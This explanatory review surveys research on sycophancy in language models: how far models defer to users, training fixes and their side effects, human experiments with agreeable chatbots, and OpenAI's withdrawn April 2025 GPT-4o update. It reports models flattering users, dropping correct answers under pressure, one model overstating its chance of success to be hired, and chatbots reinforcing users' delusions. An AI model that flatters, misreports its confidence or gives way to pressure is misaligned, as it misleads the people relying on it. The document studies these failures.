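Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, moved 1.16 log odds further toward an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. That is enough to raise an estimate of 70 per cent to 88 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 0.07 further for the user, which would raise 70 per cent to 71. GPT-4o mini also moved little further for the user (0.08), but it had already moved 0.32 for the third party, so most of its deference was to anyone who offered an opinion.

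Their other test checks whether a model's probabilities fit together. The researchers ask the model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. By Bayes' rule, these answers imply a probability for X once E is known:

P*(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X))].

Suppose a model gives X a probability of 40 per cent, and gives the evidence a probability of 60 per cent if X is true and 30 per cent if X is false. These figures imply that X has a probability of 57 per cent once the model has seen the evidence. If the model gives 65 per cent instead, it has overreacted to the evidence, and a user's opinion that pushes it to 75 per cent increases the error. If it gives 45 per cent, the same ten-point push to 55 per cent reduces the error.

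Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy increased error in some cases and reduced it in others. The increase follows almost by definition, because pushing up an estimate that is already too high makes it worse. The reduction matters more in practice, because a sycophantic model can look rational on average when its sycophancy cancels out another error.

This test doesn't need correct answers, so researchers can use it on moral questions. However, the target probability doesn't depend on the user's opinion. A model that gave a knowledgeable user's view the weight it deserved would move away from the target, and the test would count this as an error.

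Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates, using the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the extra movement toward the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12. But the model now also moved 0.66 toward a third party's opinion, which had hardly affected it before. Its total movement therefore fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers averaged several answers to each question, fine-tuning raised the total from 0.51 to 0.77. DPO lowered the total under both methods. Training a model to defer less to the user can evidently leave it more deferential to a third party.

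### Users who are always right, or always wrong

The simplest correction is to add training examples. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic exchanges in which the user's opinion was independent of the truth.

What a model learns from such examples depends on how often the users in them are right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set, based on work by Azarbal and colleagues, in which every user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Azarbal and colleagues found that a model trained this way also confirms wrong answers. Checking the training data for errors would not have revealed the problem, because every example was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected that preference data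 might have this effect.

Training a model only on examples in which the user is wrong could teach it to contradict everyone. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) guards against this by using two versions of each trivia question. In one, the user suggests a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it. In the other, the user is right and the preferred reply agrees. The experiment also includes a control model trained on the same prompts, with the preferred and rejected replies shuffled at random. If both models changed in the same way, the cause would be the extra training itself, not which replies were preferred.

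### Models that stop listening

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested for overcorrection on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the correct answer but said he was not sure. Models that had only learned to be sceptical of users rejected some of these corrections. Models whose reasoning was trained accepted 64.8 per cent (Mistral), 72.1 per cent (LLaMA 2) and 79.6 per cent (Qwen) of them.

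Asking LLaMA 2 to reason step by step, without further training, gave an even higher rate of 75.2 per cent but did little to reduce sycophancy, because the model tended to find reasons for whatever the user had said. A complete yes-man would accept every correct suggestion, so accepting them means little unless the same model also rejects wrong ones.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how well four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters resisted wrong suggestions and corrected their own errors. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note that supported the right one.

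Before any correction, the two Llama models abandoned more than 70 per cent of their right answers under pressure, compared with 50 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and 17 per cent for Qwen3 8B. The four models corrected between 54 and 64 per cent of their mistakes when given the reference note, but only 40 to 56 per cent when the user presented the same note as his own claim. So the Llama models often yielded to a user's unsupported opinion, even though they responded less to evidence from him than to the same evidence from a neutral source.

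Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train the models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the changes in Llama 3.1 8B's results, in percentage points. "Giving in" means abandoning a right answer under pressure, and "updating" means correcting a wrong answer after reading the note.

| Type of question | Trained to resist: giving in | Trained to resist: updating | Trained on both: giving in | Trained on both: updating |
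|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known people and things | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model to resist pressure weakened its updating on evidence more than it strengthened its resistance. The training would have looked successful to someone who measured only how often the model gave in. It made the Llama and Gemma models give in less often in all 12 combinations of model and question type, but in nine of them it also made the model worse at using evidence from the note or the user. Qwen3, the most resistant model before training, gave in more often on all four question types afterwards.

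Training on both goals worked better. It still failed to improve both abilities together in seven of 16 cases, three of them with Qwen3.

Ma and colleagues found a possible explanation inside the models. The neurons and attention heads (parts of the network that carry information from one word to another) involved in giving in overlapped substantially with those involved in accepting evidence. This overlap is a problem for corrections that adjust only a few components. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention heads that seemed responsible for sycophancy, which should in principle leave a model's other abilities alone. If the same heads help a model accept evidence, changing them could weaken that ability too. Ma and colleagues did not test Chen's method, but they tried to steer the models' internal activity in a way that affected giving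 in without affecting the acceptance of evidence. The gains were modest and varied from model to model.

### Answering as if the user had said nothing

Irpan and colleagues trained models to ignore the user's suggestion. They recorded how a model answered a question with no suggestion in it. Then they added to the question a user's preference for a wrong answer and trained the model to respond as it had before. In one version, the model was trained to reproduce the words of its original answer, and in the other, its original internal activity while reading the question.

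Both versions reduced sycophancy about equally well in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four Gemma models. The word-matching version did not lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and slightly raised them in two models with 27 billion parameters. It also worked better than training on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the two tied on sycophancy in the smallest model. Each model learned from its own answers, so the training did not pass on a weaker model's faults.

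A model that learned perfectly to ignore users' suggestions would repeat its own mistakes even to a user who suggested the right answer. Irpan and colleagues reported how often the models avoided a wrong suggestion and how well they did with no suggestion, so their results would not show this problem. The harm is small if the model usually knows more than the user, but it could be large if the user is describing his own symptoms.

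### Penalties and AI raters

Developers can also change the reward. Papadatos and Freedman used a linear probe, a simple detector trained on labelled examples, to identify sycophantic answers, and lowered the reward for those answers. Irpan and colleagues point out that this requires a separately trained probe and access to the reward model. If the probe also flags agreement with users who are right, the penalty will overcorrect by discouraging that agreement too.

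Replacing human raters with an AI model and written principles has had mixed results. Sycophancy was still rewarded when Gemma was the judge, but Phan, Kim and colleagues had more success with political bias in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026). They wanted Qwen3 14B to treat matching left-wing and right-wing topics alike, for instance by criticising socialism as strongly as capitalism.

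Each training topic had one left-leaning and one right-leaning example. An AI judge with a list of 38 manipulation techniques placed the model's answer on a five-point scale between them, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. On other prompts, substantive answers earned a higher reward than refusals and hedging. With about 1,000 training prompts, Qwen3's score for balanced treatment rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its score for helpfulness from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent. A different AI model judged these results, which makes it less likely that Qwen3 had merely learned to produce answers that the training judge scored highly.

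The reward had to include both balance and helpfulness. According to Phan and colleagues, a model rewarded only for balance tends to hedge, while one rewarded only for helpfulness tends to adopt whatever stance is requested in the prompt. The rubric and the examples determine what counts as balanced. If the left-leaning examples were milder than the right-leaning ones, the midpoint would lean right, and so would the trained model.

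### Rewards for being right

A reward for verified correctness removes the incentive to agree with a user who is wrong, but it still teaches a model to trust users as much as those in its training deserved. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident in its answer to a yes-or-no question, and a user disagrees. Under a proper scoring rule, the model's expected reward is highest when it states the correct Bayesian probability, which depends on how often such users are right.

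| Share of training users who are right | Best probability for the model's own answer after the user disagrees |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 8% |

If users in training are usually wrong, the model should become more confident when someone disagrees with it. If they are nearly always right, it should defer, as the model trained on common divisors did. A developer therefore has to match the users in training to the people who will use the system, or include enough information about each user for the model to tell experts from people who are guessing.

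In *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Bani-Harouni and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train models to express calibrated confidence, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. But a model calibrated on neutral questions may still agree with a mistaken user.

### Confidence as a way to be hired

Even a model that knows its chance of success may not report it honestly. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a user who gains 1 if a task is completed. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 or delegate it to an AI agent for a fee of 0.10. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 85 or 15 per cent, and reports one of these figures. It collects the fee even if it fails. There are two rounds, so a failure in the first can cost it the second fee.

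The researchers gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it to maximise its fees, described it as "strategic", and stated its true chance of success. In about 4,000 trials, it claimed to have the high chance on 56 per cent of the tasks where its true chance was 15 per cent. It almost never understated a high chance.

The agent's motive in this game is to be hired rather than to agree with the user, who has no opinion about the task for the agent to echo. The researchers also supplied the motive in a prompt, so the experiment shows how a model acts on such an incentive but not whether approval training creates one.

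The researchers varied how much the first fee counted in the model's total payoff, from 5 to 65 per cent. When the user was willing to trust a high report, the model's bluffing changed little up to a weight of 45 per cent, then rose by 12 to 16 percentage points at 65 per cent.

Bluffing makes a high report much less useful. Suppose the agent has a good chance of success on half of all tasks. If an honest agent reported 85 per cent, its chance of success would be 85 per cent, but the same report from this model would mean a chance of just under 60 per cent. With these payoffs, the user should delegate only above 60 per cent, so even a high report should not change her decision. Across the situations the researchers tested, a user who believed the reports would lose 68 per cent of the gain an honest agent could have brought her. Even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, she would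 still bear 71 per cent of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Prendergast's supervisor has the same difficulty when she tries to infer what a yes-man observed from what he reports.

In another experiment, the model answered real mathematics questions and had to estimate its chance of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right inside the game. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers was 0.14, down from 0.29 outside it.

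Paying the agent for accurate probabilities instead of for being hired would change its incentive. But Arghal and colleagues note that some scoring rules no longer guarantee honesty when the outcome depends on the user's decision or when the forecaster has a stake in it. A developer that profits whenever users rely on its system has such a stake.

### Measuring both biases before and after training

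Two studies together suggest that approval training increases both a model's own bias and its pull toward the user's view, rather than exchanging one for the other. Phan and colleagues report that Potter and colleagues found 18 language models leaned toward Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and more strongly after instruction tuning and RLHF. Perez and colleagues found that RLHF could make models agree more with users. But the two studies used different measures, and a model's political lean may not be a clean measure of its own bias.

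Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. The share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the asker said he was a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when he said he was a progressive Democrat.

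Averaging a model's answers to the two partisan askers gives a measure of its political lean that depends less on who it infers is asking. For each of the six models, this average is between about 50 and 68 per cent, closer to an even split than its answers to an unidentified asker. Some of what researchers have measured as the models' own political bias may therefore be a shift toward the presumed views of whoever is testing them.

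Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person asking would want to hear. When the asker gave no introduction, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when the asker was introduced as a progressive and 19 per cent when introduced as a conservative. This supports the idea that the models expect a liberal examiner, though a model's account of what the asker wants may not reflect what drives its answers. A model could also have taken "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like one. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats the user's identity and opinion as separate influences, and a good test of the exchange should do the same.

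No published experiment appears to have measured both political bias and sycophancy before and after the same training. Phan and colleagues come closest. They measured political bias before and after training, but their main tests don't measure whether the trained model moves toward a user's stated view. They suggest adapting their method to sycophancy, with deliberately sycophantic and contrarian answers as the two ends of the scale.

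A direct test would have two users with opposite expectations ask the model the same questions, all with known answers. Comparing the average of the two replies with the true answer would show the model's own bias, and the gap between the replies would show how far it shifts toward the user's expectation. In the invented example below, the true answer is 10, and training cuts the model's own bias from 1 to 0.2 but raises the weight it gives the user's expectation from 0.05 to 0.4.

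| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a user who expects 14 | 11.15 | 11.72 |
| Reply to a user who expects 6 | 10.75 | 8.52 |
| Average of the two replies, minus the truth | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Distance between the two replies | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| Average squared error | 0.94 | 2.57 |

Training would make the answers worse for both users and nearly triple their average squared error. A developer who looked only at the average reply would miss this and conclude that training had almost removed the model's bias.

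The test would need a starting model with a bias that raters could notice and mark down. Researchers could create one by fine-tuning a model to favour one company's products. They could then apply approval training to that model and to a control with shuffled preferences. They would also have to check how each model responds when the user is right or presents evidence, since a model could agree with users less because it was ignoring what they say. They should repeat the test at several strengths of training, because light and heavy training can move agreement in opposite directions.

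## How people respond to agreeable AI advice, in experiments and in use

In theory, a user who recognizes that an adviser is just agreeing with them only loses information, while one who believes the adviser also becomes overconfident. Experiments can show how people actually respond. The results also matter for training, because a developer who trains on users' ratings will reward whatever users approve of.

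### Support compared with blame

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, 804 people each imagined themselves in one of four real disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those told they were at fault, and were about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

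In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The effects were in the same direction but smaller, at about one point for being in the right and half a point for repair.

Participants in both experiments preferred the supportive AI. They rated its answers about 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. Participants given the supportive AI and those given the critical one called their AI objective or fair about equally often, which suggests that many took support for impartial judgment.

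The size of these effects is hard to interpret because no group in the live experiment talked to a neutral AI or to no AI at all. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The supportive version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, but an ordinary chatbot does not condemn whatever the user has done. Participants rated themselves at about 5.2 on average after support and 4.2 after criticism. If they would have said 5 without any advice, most of the gap came from the criticism, and if they would have said 4.4, most of it came from the support. No independent judge assessed the participants' own conflicts, so it is also unclear which group ended up closer to the truth.

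In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people used either a sycophantic or a neutral AI to consider conflicts with another person. Those who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. Criticism may therefore explain a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found, although blaming someone is not quite the same as being unwilling to apologise.

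### Thirty decisions, with and without advice

Testing whether agreeable advice is better or worse than none requires a comparison group that decides alone. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of thirty, most of them with real money at stake. The decisions included investing in shares, forecasting a company's earnings and dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or chatted for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat opened with a prewritten message, which participants could edit, stating their leaning.

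The chatbot's advice favoured that leaning, with 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supporting it. Yet the advice moved people the other way. Among people who decided alone, those leaning toward a higher figure chose about one standard deviation more than those leaning toward a lower one. The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, it also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would instead push people further in the direction they already leaned.

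Slanted advice can have this effect if people have already thought of most of the arguments for their own view. Suppose a user knows five arguments for investing and one against. The chatbot gives her three arguments for and two against. She already knew the three arguments for, but the two against are new to her. She now knows five arguments for and three against, so her case for investing looks weaker even though most of what she heard supported it. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a similar explanation, and add that people may discount praise they expect from a chatbot.

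They also tested a more sycophantic version, which they told to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent, and the gap barely narrowed, by 0.03 standard deviations. This version made participants more certain of their answers than the ordinary chatbot did. It also seems to have reduced their errors by less, though that difference was not always statistically significant. These results roughly match the theory's prediction that a trusting principal gets less information and becomes more confident.

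The experiment therefore shows that ordinary AI advice can be better than no advice, but it does not show that the sycophancy in that advice is harmless. To test that, Conlon and Schwardmann would also have needed an even-handed chatbot. Across their tasks, each extra percentage point of supporting considerations was associated with about 0.011 standard deviations less narrowing. If the same relation held below 62 per cent, a chatbot that gave equal time to both sides would have narrowed the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. This is a rough extrapolation, and a narrower gap is not always an improvement. For example, someone who moves toward the middle on how much to give a stranger has not necessarily made a better choice.

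People may also respond differently when a question touches their identity. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Rathje and colleagues (2025) of attitudes to four divisive political issues. Standard chatbots did not change these attitudes, but chatbots told to be sycophantic sometimes did.

### When the user depends on the AI for evidence

The chatbot in the thirty decisions helped because it raised points people had missed. A number game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* shows what can happen when an AI does not do this. Batista and Griffiths told 557 people that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers and gave them 2-4-6 as an example. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how likely they were to be right. After each of the first two guesses, an AI based on GPT-5.1 gave them another example.

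The rule was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". The example 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it seems to confirm the guess without testing it. 2-8-14 fits only the true rule, so it shows the participant that her guess is wrong.

| How the AI chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
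|---|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Most people who saw random examples did not find the rule, but they became much less sure of their wrong answers, as they should have. Among those who used the ordinary chatbot, 94 per cent ended up with a wrong answer, and average confidence rose slightly. The difference in confidence may be somewhat exaggerated, because 16 per cent of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2 per cent of the group whose guesses the AI confirmed.

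The ordinary chatbot's examples had much the same effect as deliberately confirming ones. A language model may continue 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 simply because that is the most typical continuation, which would not require any tendency to please users. A fifth group used a version that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the rate with the ordinary chatbot. With about 100 people in each group, this difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that flattery made people less likely to find the rule.

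Conlon and Schwardmann's results also suggest that the choice of evidence matters more than the tone. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Removing compliments from a chatbot's answers might therefore do little to improve users' decisions if the selection of evidence remains one-sided.

### How much agreement people want

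If users always preferred more agreement, approval training would have no natural stopping point. The evidence suggests that their appetite is limited.

When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, it resisted pressure much better but users liked it less. In their first study, 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. On five-point scales, participants rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one by about 0.8 for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The other two versions, which were told to be more sycophantic, scored no better than the ordinary one.

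Conlon and Schwardmann found a similar limit. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, though by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again.

This seems to conflict with an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots and pick one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, over a neutral one and one that challenged them. Those who chose it tended to say it had understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

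The studies are compatible if approval rises with agreement up to about the level of today's chatbots and then levels off. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with ones that withheld agreement, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain's results, which cover both parts of the range, fit this pattern. The topics also differed, and people discussing a personal dilemma may want more support than people choosing an investment.

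A developer who relies on ratings would then have little reason to make a chatbot more sycophantic, but would lose approval by making it franker. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have settled on the level of sycophancy users like best.

Whether people dislike disagreement itself is less clear. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so users may have objected to the tone rather than the disagreement. If so, a developer could recover some of the lost approval by making the model more polite, without giving up accuracy.

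### Approval without better results

Users thought less of the accurate model, and there was no clear evidence that it served them better. Participants in the policy study changed their opinion in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. They became less confident in 14 per cent of discussions with the accurate version and 4 per cent with the ordinary one, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

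In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the accurate version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for users of the ordinary one. Overall, the emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, with no detectable difference between versions. These tasks were poor tests of accuracy because the policy questions had no correct answers, and the emails were simple complaints to a shop and a property manager that many people could write well without help.

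In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. People first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5 or a human adviser, or made it without advice. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

People rated the AI far above the human advisers for trustworthiness, rationality and the quality of its advice. They also found it more sycophantic. An automated check of the conversations found that the AI affirmed what the person planned in 87 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. This is a fairer comparison than the one by Cheng and colleagues, who took most of their human answers from Reddit, where, as Maier and colleagues point out, people tend to argue.

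Agreement may not explain the higher ratings, though. GPT-5.5 wrote about 525 words per conversation and the human advisers about 65, so people may have rewarded the AI for its effort. It also gave more facts and explained its recommendations more often.

The average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect that would matter to the charity. The figures are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1. The experiment also compared an AI with people rather than with a less sycophantic AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of agreement.

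When Maier and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model accommodated the participants' perspective.

In the terms of the economic models, the expert's own bias almost vanished from the advice and a pull toward the principal replaced it. That may even be desirable here, because the money would belong to the participant, and an adviser who told everyone to give it all away would be ignoring what they wanted. Deferring to the participant in the same way would be harmful if the question were whether to see a doctor about a lump.

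### Three weeks of agreement

All of these experiments involved short conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI conversations as part of the study.

People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it and found the conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral one, but they were no more certain of their views. They still preferred to ask friends and family for advice rather than the AI, but less strongly, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

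Ibrahim and colleagues think that an adviser who always understands makes ordinary friends seem like harder work. The effect on satisfaction was small, and they had registered that measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, the economic models leave out a harm. In those models, a yes-man wastes one report but does not make the principal less satisfied with her other advisers.

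### Rare and severe cases

An average effect close to zero can hide severe harm to a few people. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. In one case, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to think he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

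Experiments like those above would almost certainly miss this. If it happened to one user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,500 people would have about a one-in-seven chance of including at least one case. Most participants also talked to the AI for minutes, while Torres talked to his for weeks.

Case reports show what happened to people who used a chatbot heavily, but not what would have happened without it, or how many heavy users came to no harm. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues show that sycophancy could produce such cases even among perfectly rational users, which makes a causal link plausible but does not measure it.

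Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic may not be enough protection. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. In the simulations, this knowledge did not fully protect ideally rational users either.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On his blog, Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the fuller one OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

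OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

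An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.4 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 1 point lower in users' ratings. If the ratings have 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour it. If the weight rose from 20 to 30 per cent through two separate five-point changes, each would look harmless alone, because the frank answer would still lead at 25 per cent.

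Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

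The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores better on a test based on such ratings. The expert testers were the only check that did not depend on users' approval or on tests designed for other problems.

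OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It acknowledged that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. One user complained in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

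People in the A/B test had liked the update, but users complained within days of its release. One possible reason is that users give a thumbs-up to a single answer. They may enjoy the first compliment but notice by the twentieth that the model praises everything. The test also measured the average reaction of a small group, which could have been favourable even if a minority strongly disliked the change.

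### What one update can show about cause

GPT-4o's answers became more balanced when OpenAI restored the old version, which is good evidence that something in the update had made the model more sycophantic. But OpenAI had introduced the new reward signal together with the changes to memory and data, so the withdrawal does not show which change was responsible. OpenAI wrote only that each "may have played a part". It thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

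A developer could separate the causes by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring sycophancy in each version. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes such a comparison or gives a figure for how much more sycophantic the update was. OpenAI was also explaining its own mistake, although in the second account it was candid about deciding to ignore the testers' doubts.

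OpenAI published no data on what users decided or believed after talking to the updated model, so the accounts cannot show how many people it misled. But the case does show that a model can pass a test of user approval and still be one that its developer considers unfit for release. If a developer trains a model for approval and also tests it only by approval, the test will miss bad advice that users like.

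### Measuring sycophancy since the update

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a release if the model is sycophantic, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, it also promised to let users choose among several personalities. Offering that choice could work against the other measures, since more than half of the people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic chatbot.

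Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic version. There was no significant trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024. Of these studies, this is the broadest test by researchers outside the companies, but it covers only each model's first reply, and another AI model rated the replies.

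Naveed and Fain ran more tests on one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table gives some of their results for the ordinary model and for versions told to be accurate or strongly sycophantic.

| Behaviour | Accurate version | Ordinary model | Strongly sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the user in social situations | 50% | 78% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 20% | 50% | 72% |
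| Finds both people in the same conflict not at fault when each tells it from their own side | 19% | 25% | 63% |
| Is more positive about a piece of work when the user says they like it (ties excluded) | 65% | 95% | 90% |

The ordinary model was close to the accurate version when it judged conflicts, but it was at least as sycophantic as the strongly sycophantic version when it gave feedback on work the user liked. A developer could call the model fairly independent by reporting only the first result, and a critic could call it a flatterer by reporting only the second.

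OpenAI describes the safety tests for its big launches in public documents called system cards. A sycophancy score there would mean little unless the developer explained which behaviour it had tested, who or what had judged the answers, and how the model responded to users who were right. With those details, outsiders could repeat the test on the released model. They would still depend on the developer for the information that mattered most in April 2025: how much weight users' ratings had in training, and what the testers thought before the release.
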